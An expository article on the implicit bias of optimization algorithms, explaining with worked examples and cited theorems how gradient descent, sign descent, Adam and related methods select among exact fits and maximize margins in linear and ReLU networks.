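# How gradient descent, learning rate and adaptive optimizers choose among solutions that fit the training data exactly

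## How an optimizer can choose between exact fits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. An optimizer is a rule for changing the parameters in many small steps to lower that loss. A large network can have far more parameters than training examples, and then many settings of the parameters reproduce the training data exactly. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of these solutions rather than others when no explicit penalty in the loss favors them.

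Optimizers were long judged mainly by speed. In their position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trace this habit to convex optimization, the study of bowl-shaped losses. They argue that in neural networks the optimizer also affects what kind of solution training reaches, and even which functions an architecture can learn in practice. They describe optimizers for convex losses as differing only in speed, which is right if the bowl has a single lowest point. If the bottom is a flat trough, two optimizers can stop at different places along it, and this can happen even in linear regression with two parameters.

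### The zero-loss set

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from a list $x$ of $d$ features by a weighted sum, $\langle w,x\rangle = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$. With $N$ training examples $(x_n,y_n)$, an exact fit (an interpolating solution) has to satisfy $N$ equations in $d$ unknowns. The zero-loss set contains every weight vector that does so:

$$\mathcal{G}=\{w:\ \langle w,x_n\rangle=y_n\ \text{ for } n=1,\dots,N\}.$$

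Each equation removes at most one dimension of freedom. If $N$ is smaller than $d$ and the equations do not contradict one another, $\mathcal{G}$ is a flat set of dimension at least $d-N$. With a million parameters and fifty thousand examples, the weights can move in at least 950,000 independent directions without changing any training prediction. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that in this setting, if one exact fit exists, there are infinitely many.

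The loss and its gradient are zero at every exact fit, so the loss values can't be used to rank these fits, and plain gradient descent stays at whichever one it reaches. Changing the loss does little to help. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, observe that the set of exact fits $\mathcal{G}$ is the same for every loss minimized only at the correct output, including the squared error and the Huber loss. Any preference among exact fits must therefore come from something other than the loss values, such as the path the optimizer takes.

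In a neural network the equations are nonlinear, and the zero-loss set is usually a connected, curved surface with many flat directions. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples is then only a rough guide, because an exact fit may not exist and training may not find one. In classification with the logistic loss, a standard choice for yes-or-no labels, a linear classifier that gets every label right can always lower its loss further by scaling up its weights, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. This is true for every weight direction that separates the two classes. For such losses, the proofs use margins to describe which direction the weights settle into.

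### The update rules

Let $\theta_t$ stand for all the parameters at step $t$, stacked into one vector. The learning rate $\eta$ is the number that multiplies each update direction, and the gradient $g_t=\nabla L(\theta_t)$ lists the slope of the training loss $L$ with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent (GD) steps against the gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t.$$

As $\eta$ goes to zero the steps merge into a continuous path, gradient flow, which many proofs analyze in place of the real algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses $\tilde g_t$, the gradient of the loss on a random batch of training examples:

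$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\tilde g_t.$$

Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$, between 0 and 1, of the previous move:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t+\beta\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}).$$

This is Polyak's "heavy ball" form. Nesterov's variant evaluates the gradient slightly ahead, at $\theta_t+\beta(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$.

Sign descent keeps only the sign of each slope:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t).$$

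The function $\mathrm{sign}$ turns each positive entry into $+1$, each negative entry into $-1$ and leaves zeros unchanged. A parameter with a slope of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with a slope of 1,000.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed the optimizer of that name, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the root of a running average of its square:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

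Here $m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t$ averages the gradient and $v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$ averages its square, separately for each parameter; $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam corrects this at step $t$, counted from 1, by dividing the average gradient by $1-\beta_1^t$ and the average square by $1-\beta_2^t$. The results are $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The stability constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba's default values are $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, so the gradient is averaged over about ten steps and its square over about a thousand. With $\epsilon=0$, multiplying every gradient by a hundred leaves the update unchanged, because the factor cancels. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are also zero, Adam is sign descent.

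AdamW first shrinks every parameter by a common factor, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of this weight decay:

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

AdamW applies weight decay separately from the adaptive gradient step. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that if one added $\lambda\theta_t$ to the gradient instead, Adam would divide it by a different amount for each parameter and so shrink parameters at different rates. Weight decay explicitly pulls parameters toward zero, so the solution AdamW reaches depends on both that pull and the implicit bias of the update.

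Muon treats each weight matrix $W_t$ as a whole. In the notation of Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, its rule is

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,U_tV_t^{\top}.$$

The two factors come from $M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)G_t$, a running average of the gradient matrix $G_t$. The singular value decomposition of this average is $M_t=U_t\Sigma_tV_t^{\top}$, where $\top$ denotes the transpose. The columns of $U_t$ and of $V_t$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_t$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly $M_t$ acts along each pair of directions. Muon drops $\Sigma_t$, which gives every direction with a nonzero singular value a strength of one. Practical implementations approximate this with a few Newton–Schulz iterations, a short sequence of matrix multiplications. Spectral descent is the version with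 exact computation and no momentum.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose the only training example has features $(1,2)$ and target 5. The weights fit it exactly when $w_1+2w_2=5$, which is a line in the plane. The loss is $\tfrac12r^2$, where $r=w_1+2w_2-5$ is the error, so the gradient is $r\cdot(1,2)$. Training starts at $(0,0)$.

That gradient is always a multiple of $(1,2)$, so gradient descent from the origin stays on the line through $(1,2)$. At the point $s\cdot(1,2)$ the error is $5s-5$, and one step multiplies the remaining gap $1-s$ by $1-5\eta$. A learning rate of 0.1 halves the gap at each step, so the run passes through $(0.5,1)$, $(0.75,1.5)$ and $(0.875,1.75)$ as it converges to $(1,2)$. Any learning rate between 0 and 0.4 gives the same endpoint. Above 0.4 the run diverges because the step is too large for the sharpness of the loss.

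The endpoint is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, the length of the weight vector. Every exact fit has the form $(1,2)+c\,(2,-1)$ for some number $c$, since $(2,-1)$ is perpendicular to the training input and adding it doesn't change the training prediction. The squared length is $5+5c^2$, which is smallest at $c=0$.

Sign descent moves along $(1,1)$ because both slopes are negative until the error vanishes. Each step adds $\eta$ to both coordinates, so with $\eta=1/3$ the fifth step lands on $(5/3,5/3)$. (With $\eta=0.1$, both coordinates would end up alternating between 1.6 and 1.7, so in general the learning rate has to shrink before sign descent can settle.) Of all the exact fits, $(5/3,5/3)$ has the smallest maximum absolute coordinate. Every exact fit has $w_1+2w_2=5$, and this sum cannot exceed three times the larger of $|w_1|$ and $|w_2|$, so the larger one must be at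 least $5/3$.

Adam with $\epsilon=0$ follows the same ray as sign descent. The second slope is always twice the first, so its running average and the root of its averaged square are both twice as large. Adam divides one by the other, so the 2 cancels and both coordinates get equal steps. Wilson and colleagues prove a general version for a matrix $X$ whose rows are the training inputs and a vector $y$ of targets. If $X\,\mathrm{sign}(X^{\top}y)$ is a multiple of $y$, then Adam, started from zero with $\epsilon$ omitted, stays on the line along $\mathrm{sign}(X^{\top}y)$ and can reach only the exact fit on that line. In the example, $\mathrm{sign}(X^{\top}y)=(1,1)$. As with sign descent, the learning rate must allow the run to converge. With the default $\epsilon$, the two coordinates of the first step differ by only about one part in a billion, whereas an $\epsilon$ far larger than the gradients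 would send Adam along $(1,2)$.

On the new input $(2,-1)$, the fit $(1,2)$ predicts $2\cdot1-1\cdot2=0$, and the fit $(5/3,5/3)$ predicts $10/3-5/3=5/3$. The exact fit $(1,2)+c\,(2,-1)$ predicts $5c$, so for any number there is an exact fit that predicts it. Nothing in the training data favors 0 over $5/3$. For the same reason, Zhao cautions that implicit bias does not guarantee good generalization, and that a short weight vector helps only if it suits the process that generated the data.

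Starting from $(3,0)$ instead would change both answers, with gradient descent stopping at $(3.4,0.8)$ and sign descent at $(11/3,2/3)$. The way the model is written also matters. If the second feature is measured in units twice as large, the training input becomes $(1,1)$, and gradient descent and sign descent follow the same line to the same fit. A bigger change is to write $w_1=u_1^2$ and $w_2=u_2^2$ and run gradient flow on $u_1$ and $u_2$ from a tiny, equal, positive start. Zhao works through this change for a nearly identical equation. Each weight now grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so $w_2$ becomes much larger than $w_1$, and the endpoint approaches $(0,5/2)$ as the start shrinks toward zero.

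| Method, from zero or very near it | Endpoint | Euclidean norm | Largest coordinate | Sum of coordinates | Prediction at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Sign descent; Adam with ε = 0 | (5/3, 5/3) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Gradient flow on the square roots of the weights | (0, 5/2) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The gradient-descent result holds for any number of equations. In linear regression, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so the weights can move only within the span of the training inputs. Only one exact fit can be reached this way, and it is the one nearest the starting point. Gunasekar and colleagues show that neither the learning rate nor the batch size changes this fit, provided the run converges to zero loss. The same holds with momentum if the weights start at zero. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty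 on the squared length of the weights, also approaches the fit reached from zero as its penalty shrinks to zero.

The sign-descent result does not extend as easily to several equations. With one equation, the signs of the slopes cannot change before the error reaches zero, but with two, the relative sizes of the errors change during training and a sign can flip. Gunasekar and colleagues found a failure of this sort in steepest descent, a family of methods that picks the best direction relative to a chosen measure of step length. On a problem with two equations and three unknowns, using the measure they denote $\ell_{4/3}$, the endpoint depended on the learning rate, and even in the limit of infinitely small steps it was not the exact fit that was smallest in that measure. According to *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023), gradient descent was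 the only method using gradients alone for which anyone had shown a bias independent of the learning rate in both squared-loss regression and logistic classification.

### Parameters, function and objective

In the regression example, different weights always give different predictions, but in a neural network, different weights can give the same predictions. A claim about an optimizer's bias can therefore concern the network's parameters, the function it computes on inputs outside the training data, or the objective the trained system has learned.

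Different parameters can compute the same function. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so halving the weights that enter the unit and doubling the weight that leaves it doesn't change the network's output. An optimizer may well favor one of these settings over the other, as Zhao notes, but someone who only uses the network can't tell them apart. Even if a theorem establishes that some norm of the parameters is as small as possible, it may still be unclear what the network outputs on a particular new image.

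A learned objective is the outcome that a trained system's behavior consistently pursues, including in situations absent from training. The two-parameter model has none because it only returns a number. Suppose someone trains a simulated robot to carry parcels to the reception desk, and the desk is beside the main entrance in every training building. A robot that heads for the desk and one that heads for the entrance can both score perfectly. Watching either robot in a building with the desk upstairs shows only one output on a new input. The desk counts as a robot's objective only if the robot seeks out desks across many unfamiliar layouts, and a robot that wanders once the desk has moved may have no stable objective. Predicting a learned objective therefore requires more than predicting single outputs, and far more than predicting a norm.

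### What counts as a forecast

From here on, a forecast is a statement about a trained network that someone makes before training and then checks on new inputs. It is based on the data, the architecture, the initialization and the optimizer with its settings. "Gradient descent from zero will predict 0 at $(2,-1)$" is a forecast because it follows from the equation, the starting point and the update rule, and a run could refute it. "The model will predict 5 at $(1,2)$" does not test for bias, because every exact fit predicts 5 there. Using a property measured in a trained network to explain that network's test results is explanation after the fact. This can be valuable, but a forecast cannot be based on a property that only training reveals.

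Many of the mathematical results can help forecast which solution training will reach if it fits the data exactly, but not whether a real network will achieve such a fit. Zhao also lists ways an actual training run differs from the idealized path, including finite learning rates, random batches, momentum and adaptive updates.

There are four kinds of evidence. Theorems derive the endpoint of training from stated assumptions, mostly for simple models. Averaged equations describe the overall course of training without its step-to-step fluctuations, and researchers test them by comparing their predictions with real training runs. Controlled experiments hold the data and architecture fixed and change only the optimizer or the learning rate. Comparisons of larger models are closest to systems in use, but several things tend to change at once in them.

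## Proofs that gradient descent maximizes the margin

In the regression with two weights, the exact fit that gradient descent reached depended on where training started. With the logistic loss on two separable classes, the starting point stops mattering in the long run, because the weights grow without limit and it becomes a vanishing share of them. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved which direction gradient descent approaches for linear classifiers.

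### The linear theorem

A linear classifier labels an input $x$ by the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. Each training example has a label $y_n$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the data are linearly separable if some $w$ gives every example the right sign. It shortens the formulas to replace $x_n$ by $y_nx_n$, so that a correct prediction always means a positive score $\langle w,x_n\rangle$. The margin of $w$ is its smallest score divided by its length,

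$$\gamma(w)=\min_n\frac{\langle w,x_n\rangle}{\|w\|},$$

which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, looks for the direction with the largest margin explicitly, by solving

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle w,x_n\rangle\ge 1\ \text{ for all } n.$$

Minimizing the length of the weight vector with the smallest score held at 1 is equivalent to maximizing the smallest score with the length held fixed. The support vectors are the examples whose score under $\hat w$ is exactly 1.

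Suppose the data are separable, the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail (as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-u})$ is for a score $u$), and the learning rate is below a bound set by the curvature of the loss. Then gradient descent from any starting point follows

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t).$$

For almost every dataset the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded, and for the exceptions it grows no faster than $\log\log t$. In both cases the first term grows faster than the remainder, so $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ converges to $\hat w/\|\hat w\|$, even though the loss contains no margin term and no penalty on the norm of $w$.

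In a toy dataset from the same paper, the support vectors are $(0.5,1.5)$ and $(1.5,0.5)$ in the positive class and their mirror images through the origin in the negative class. Here $\hat w=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, with a margin of about 1.41. The vector $(1,3)$ also labels these four points correctly, but with a margin of 0.95. On the new input $(2,-1)$, $\hat w$ gives a score of $+\tfrac12$ and $(1,3)$ gives $-1$, so they assign it different labels. By the theorem, gradient descent converges to the classifier that labels this input $+1$, whatever the initialization.

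### Why the weights take that direction

The argument is easiest to follow with the exponential loss, $\mathcal L(w)=\sum_n e^{-\langle w,x_n\rangle}$. Let $w_*$ be any vector that separates the data. Its inner product with the gradient is

$$\langle w_*,\nabla\mathcal L(w)\rangle=-\sum_n e^{-\langle w,x_n\rangle}\langle w_*,x_n\rangle .$$

Every term in the sum is positive, so the gradient is nonzero at every finite $w$ and the loss has no finite minimizer. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero. Here the gradient can approach zero only if every score goes to infinity, which takes the loss to zero and the length of $w$ to infinity.

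A single training example whose only feature equals 1 is enough to find how fast the weight grows. Gradient flow obeys $dw/dt=e^{-w}$, and from $w=0$ the solution is $w=\log(1+t)$, with loss $e^{-w}=1/(1+t)$. Each unit added to the weight shrinks the gradient by a factor of $e\approx2.7$, so the next unit takes about 2.7 times as long.

With several examples, suppose for now that the direction of $w(t)$ does converge. Then $w(t)=g(t)\,w_\infty+\rho(t)$, where $g(t)$ goes to infinity and $\rho(t)$ is small beside it. The negative gradient becomes

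$$-\nabla\mathcal L=\sum_n e^{-g(t)\langle w_\infty,x_n\rangle}\,e^{-\rho(t)^\top x_n}\,x_n .$$

The examples with the smallest $\langle w_\infty,x_n\rangle$ come to dominate this sum. If we scale $w_\infty$ so that the smallest inner product is 1, then $g(t)=\log t$. An example on the margin then has a weight of about $e^{-\log t}=1/t$ in the gradient, and an example twice as far from the boundary has a weight of about $1/t^2$. After a thousand steps, the nearer example has roughly a thousand times the weight of the farther one.

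The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all the steps taken. Since the length of $w$ diverges, the start and the early steps become negligible, and the limit must be a combination of the support vectors alone:

$$\hat w=\sum_n\alpha_nx_n,\qquad \alpha_n\ge0,\qquad \alpha_n=0\ \text{ unless }\ \langle\hat w,x_n\rangle=1 .$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the SVM problem, the first-order conditions that any constrained optimum must satisfy. The SVM problem is convex, so a vector that satisfies them is the solution. In the toy dataset, adding $(0.5,1.5)$ and $(1.5,0.5)$ with equal weights gives a multiple of $(1,1)$.

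This sketch assumed that the direction converges, which is the hard part to prove. Soudry and colleagues substitute $\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$ into the update rule. The step from $\hat w\log t$ to $\hat w\log(t+1)$ is about $\hat w/t$, which cancels the leading part of the gradient step. Outside some degenerate cases, the remainder changes the length of $\rho$ by at most a constant times $t^{-\nu}$ with $\nu>1$. These changes have a finite sum, so $\rho$ stays bounded.

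### How long it takes

The loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance between the normalized weights and the maximum-margin direction falls only like $1/\log t$, because the weights are the sum of a term in that direction that grows like $\log t$ and a remainder that stays bounded. For the degenerate datasets, the distance can be larger by a factor of $\log\log t$. Going from a thousand to a million steps divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the error in direction, since $\log t$ doubles from 6.9 to 13.8. Halving the error again takes a trillion steps. A forecast based on the limit can therefore be wrong for inputs near the boundary at any practical training length, even when the loss is already tiny.

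The slow rate also has an odd effect on validation data, the held-out examples that practitioners use to decide when to stop. If $\hat w$ misclassifies even one of them, the loss on that example grows like $\log t$, since the weights keep getting longer and the classifier more confident. The validation loss can rise while the number of validation errors falls. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes:

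| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The theorem does not cover this network. Most of the improvement came before the network fitted every label. From epoch 2,000 to 4,000, when training error was zero, validation error changed by 0.02 percentage points. The pattern is consistent with a slowly growing margin, but the practical benefit by that stage was close to zero.

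### Which conditions matter

Whether gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin solution depends on the tail of the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to losses whose slope shrinks faster than any power of the score, subject to technical conditions, and showed that it fails for polynomial tails. If the slope of the loss falls like $u^{-M}$, an example with twice the score of a support vector has $2^{-M}$ times its weight in the gradient, however long training lasts. The limit therefore depends on the more distant examples as well as the support vectors.

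Among the loss tails that Nacson and colleagues analyzed, the exponential one makes the margin converge fastest at a fixed learning rate, but only at a rate of $1/\log t$. The margin converges much faster with a variable learning rate. With the exponential loss, they divided each gradient by the current loss to offset the gradient's shrinkage, and used steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The margin then approaches its maximum at a rate of $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.014 after a million steps, compared with 0.072 for $1/\log t$. In experiments with a two-layer ReLU network on the MNIST handwritten digits, normalized steps gave a test error of 1.4% and ordinary gradient descent gave 1.91%.

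If an intercept $b$ is added by appending a constant feature of 1 to every input, the theorem still holds for the longer weight vector. But gradient descent then minimizes $\|w\|^2+b^2$, so the boundary differs from that of the usual SVM, which doesn't penalize $b$. Momentum made no visible difference to the limit in Soudry and colleagues' experiments. Adam did not approach the Euclidean maximum margin on a stretched version of the toy data even after two million epochs, and the theorems about Adam concern margins in other norms.

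### Large constant learning rates

The original proof requires a learning rate small enough for the loss to fall at every step. Practitioners often use larger rates, which make the loss go up and down as it declines overall. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the same maximum-margin direction at any constant learning rate. They assume that the support vectors span the data and that each has a strictly positive $\alpha_n$ in the formula for $\hat w$.

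The proof splits the weights into a part along $\hat w$ and a part perpendicular to it. The part along $\hat w$ grows at least like $\log t$. The perpendicular part stays bounded despite the oscillations and converges to a fixed vector that does not depend on the learning rate.

The perpendicular part stays bounded because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size. A misclassified example therefore contributes a gradient no longer than the example itself, no matter how wrong the prediction is. The slope of the exponential loss has no upper limit. For the two examples $(\gamma,1)$ and $(\gamma,-1)$, both with label $+1$, the maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$. With $\gamma=0.2$, a learning rate of 4 and a start at $(0,1)$, gradient descent on the exponential loss takes the second weight from 1 to $-8.4$ and then to about 10,900. Wu and colleagues show that its sign flips at every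 step from then on and that the loss goes to infinity. With the logistic loss and the same settings, the second weight can never exceed 4 in size. At small learning rates the two losses lead to the same direction, so an analysis restricted to gradient flow would miss this difference.

The guarantee for large steps describes the limit of training, and the constants in its bounds grow exponentially with the learning rate $\eta$. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) studied how fast the loss falls. They showed that, for large $\eta$, the oscillating phase ends after a number of steps at most proportional to $\eta$, and that after $t$ more steps the loss is about $1/(\eta t)$, up to logarithmic factors. If training lasts $T$ steps, $\eta$ can therefore be set proportional to $T$ to reach a final loss near $1/T^2$. They also proved that, on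 a dataset of two examples, a constant learning rate small enough to keep the loss from ever rising cannot do better than a multiple of $1/T$.

Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, have since found the worst-case length of the oscillating phase. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with a fixed and sufficiently small margin, it grows like

$$(\log\eta)^{\min\{n-2,\,d-2\}}.$$

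With two examples or two dimensions, the exponent is zero, so the length has a bound that does not depend on $\eta$. Crawshaw and Liu had conjectured that such a bound exists in every dimension, but the formula disproves this. The extra time arises because one example can contribute almost nothing to the current update while the others slowly move the weights to where it contributes substantially again. The loss can keep oscillating even after the model classifies every training example correctly.

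These faster rates concern the loss, and a low loss does not imply a large margin. If $\eta$ grows with the budget, Wu and colleagues' bound on the length of the weights grows in proportion to $\eta$, which they say prevents them from proving a good margin. As a rough estimate, if oscillations leave a component of size $\eta$ in the wrong direction, a component that grows like $\log t$ needs around $e^\eta$ steps to catch up, or nearly half a billion for $\eta=20$. The true wait may be much shorter, because the wrong component also shrinks. But for very large learning rates, the current theorem covers only how fast the loss falls, not which classifier a run of realistic length produces.

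### From linear classifiers to homogeneous networks

Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies directly to a deep ReLU network only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer and the units eventually stop switching on and off. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which all layers learn. They used the fact that a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms is homogeneous of degree $L$, meaning that multiplying all its parameters by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. The predicted labels therefore depend only on the direction of the parameters, as in the linear case.

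Let $q_n(\theta)$ be the network's output on example $n$ times the label $y_n$, so that a positive value means a correct prediction. The normalized margin is

$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_n q_n(\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

Lyu and Li assume that the loss has an exponential tail and that, at some point in training, it is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. For the exponential loss $\mathcal L=\sum_ne^{-q_n}$, the threshold is 1, because if the sum is below 1, every term is below 1 and so every $q_n$ is positive. The theorem does not cover whether training reaches this threshold. For ReLU networks, the result applies to gradient flow. The version for gradient descent requires a suitably small learning rate and a network that is twice differentiable in its parameters, which excludes ReLU networks.

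The normalized margin can dip for short stretches, so Lyu and Li follow a smoothed version. For the exponential loss it is

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The loss is at least its largest term and at most $N$ times that term, where $N$ is the number of examples. The two margins therefore differ by at most $\log N/\|\theta\|^L$, which goes to zero as the parameter norm grows.

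Where the network is differentiable, a short calculation shows that $\tilde\gamma$ never falls under gradient flow. Homogeneity implies $\langle\theta,\nabla q_n\rangle=Lq_n$. With $\nu=\sum_ne^{-q_n}q_n$, this gives $\langle\theta,-\nabla\mathcal L\rangle=L\nu$, and then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}-\frac{L^2\nu}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

The first term comes from the falling loss and the second from the growing parameters. Every $q_n$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, so $\nu\ge\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$. The gradient is at least as long as its component along $\theta$, so $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|\ge L\nu/\|\theta\|$. Together, these inequalities imply that the first term is at least as large as the second. The smoothed margin can stop growing only where the gradient is parallel to the parameter vector.

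That condition leads to the second half of the theorem. The network's counterpart of the SVM problem is to minimize $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ subject to $q_n(\theta)\ge1$ for all $n$. Its KKT points satisfy the constraints and

$$\theta=\sum_n\lambda_n\nabla q_n(\theta),\qquad\lambda_n\ge0,\qquad\lambda_n=0\ \text{ unless }\ q_n(\theta)=1.$$

Lyu and Li prove that every limit point of $\theta(t)/\|\theta(t)\|$ lies in the direction of such a point. The loss falls like $1/(t(\log t)^{2-2/L})$ and the length of the parameter vector grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, which reduce to the rates for linear models when $L=1$. The length grows more slowly in deeper networks, for example like the cube root of $\log t$ in a network with three layers.

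A result about "every limit point" does not prove that the direction of the weights converges. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function, shaped like a Mexican hat with a spiral groove, on which gradient flow circles forever. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020), Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge under gradient flow for homogeneous networks built from standard parts such as ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers, again once the loss is low enough. For deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers, they also showed that each normalized weight matrix tends to the form $v_jv_{j-1}^\top$, with the output direction of one layer matching the input direction of the next.

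### Margins measured during training

Lyu and Li checked the growth of the margin on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST they trained convolutional networks with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, with and without bias terms. The normalized margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but slowly, and reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. They then raised the learning rate as the loss fell, much as Nacson and colleagues had done for linear models. The margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, and the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$, far smaller than the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic. (The absolute sizes mean little, because $\|\theta\|^L$ depends on the architecture.)

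*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), a paper on how machine learning research should test its ideas, cites these experiments as a good example to follow. The theory predicts that the normalized margin keeps rising after the training error reaches zero, and it did in the experiments. This prediction meets the requirement of being stated in advance and open to refutation. It also held outside the theory's assumptions of gradient flow and a homogeneous network, since the experiments used SGD on a network with bias terms, which make it non-homogeneous.

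But the quantity it predicts depends only on the parameters and the training set. The closest link to new inputs is robustness. For fully connected ReLU networks, the normalized margin on an example is a lower bound on how far one must move that example to change its predicted label. Lyu and Li observed that this kind of robustness improved noticeably with longer training, on both training and test images. The margin can also rise during training and still end far below its largest possible value.

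### What a KKT point leaves open

In the linear case, the margin problem is convex, so only the maximum-margin solution satisfies the KKT conditions. For a neural network, the constraints $q_n(\theta)\ge1$ are not convex in general, and a point can satisfy the KKT conditions without being a global or even a local optimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) that gradient flow reaches a global optimum of the margin problem in fully connected linear networks if the loss goes to zero. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they found counterexamples in which the limit is not even a local optimum.

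A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see how this goes wrong. Its output is

$$f(x)=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_1,x\rangle)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_2,x\rangle),$$

and the training inputs are $x_1=(0.96,0.28)$ and $x_2=(-0.96,0.28)$, both with label $+1$. Suppose that $w_1$ starts at $(0,1)$ with $v_1=1$, and $w_2$ at $(0,-1)$. The second neuron outputs zero on both examples, so its gradient is zero and training never changes it. The first neuron has to fit both examples by itself. By symmetry their sideways pulls cancel, and $w_1$ grows straight upward with $v_1$ equal to its length.

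When both have size $a$, the network's score on each example is $0.28a^2$ and the squared length of the trained parameters is $2a^2$. As $a$ grows, the second neuron's parameters become negligible in comparison, so the normalized margin tends to $0.28a^2/(2a^2) = 0.14$.

A better solution uses a separate neuron for each example. The vector $w_1$ points along $x_1$ and $w_2$ along $x_2$, each with length $a$, and both output weights equal $a$. Each example then activates only its own neuron, so both scores are $a^2$. The squared length of the full parameter vector is $4a^2$, so the margin is $a^2/4a^2 = 0.25$.

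The first solution is not a local optimum either. Tilting $w_1$ slightly toward $x_1$ and switching on a small second neuron along $x_2$ to make up for the reduced margin there raises the overall margin above 0.14. Yet the first solution satisfies the KKT conditions, because at the limit the second neuron's normalized parameters are all zero and so is every derivative with respect to them. Changing the initialization slightly doesn't help as long as the second neuron starts switched off on both examples, because it then stays off, and one neuron alone cannot achieve a margin above 0.14.

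The failure affects predictions. On the new input $(1,-0.1)$, the solution with margin 0.25 gives a clearly positive score. In the trained network, the first neuron is off at this input and the second is on, so the label depends on the sign of $v_2$, which was set at random before training and never updated. Knowing only that gradient flow ends at a KKT point is therefore not enough to predict the label. Someone who also knew the initialization could predict it, but by following the training run rather than by using the margin.

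### One ReLU neuron with squared loss

Regression is less favorable still, because with the squared loss the weights stop at a finite exact fit, so early training can permanently affect which fit is reached. A linear model started at zero still reaches the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) looked for a similar rule for a single ReLU neuron, $x\mapsto\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w,x\rangle)$. The rule would be a function $R(w)$, chosen once for all datasets, such that whenever gradient flow reaches an exact fit, that fit has the smallest $R$ of all exact fits. They proved that only trivial functions have this property, such as a constant, which doesn't distinguish between fits.

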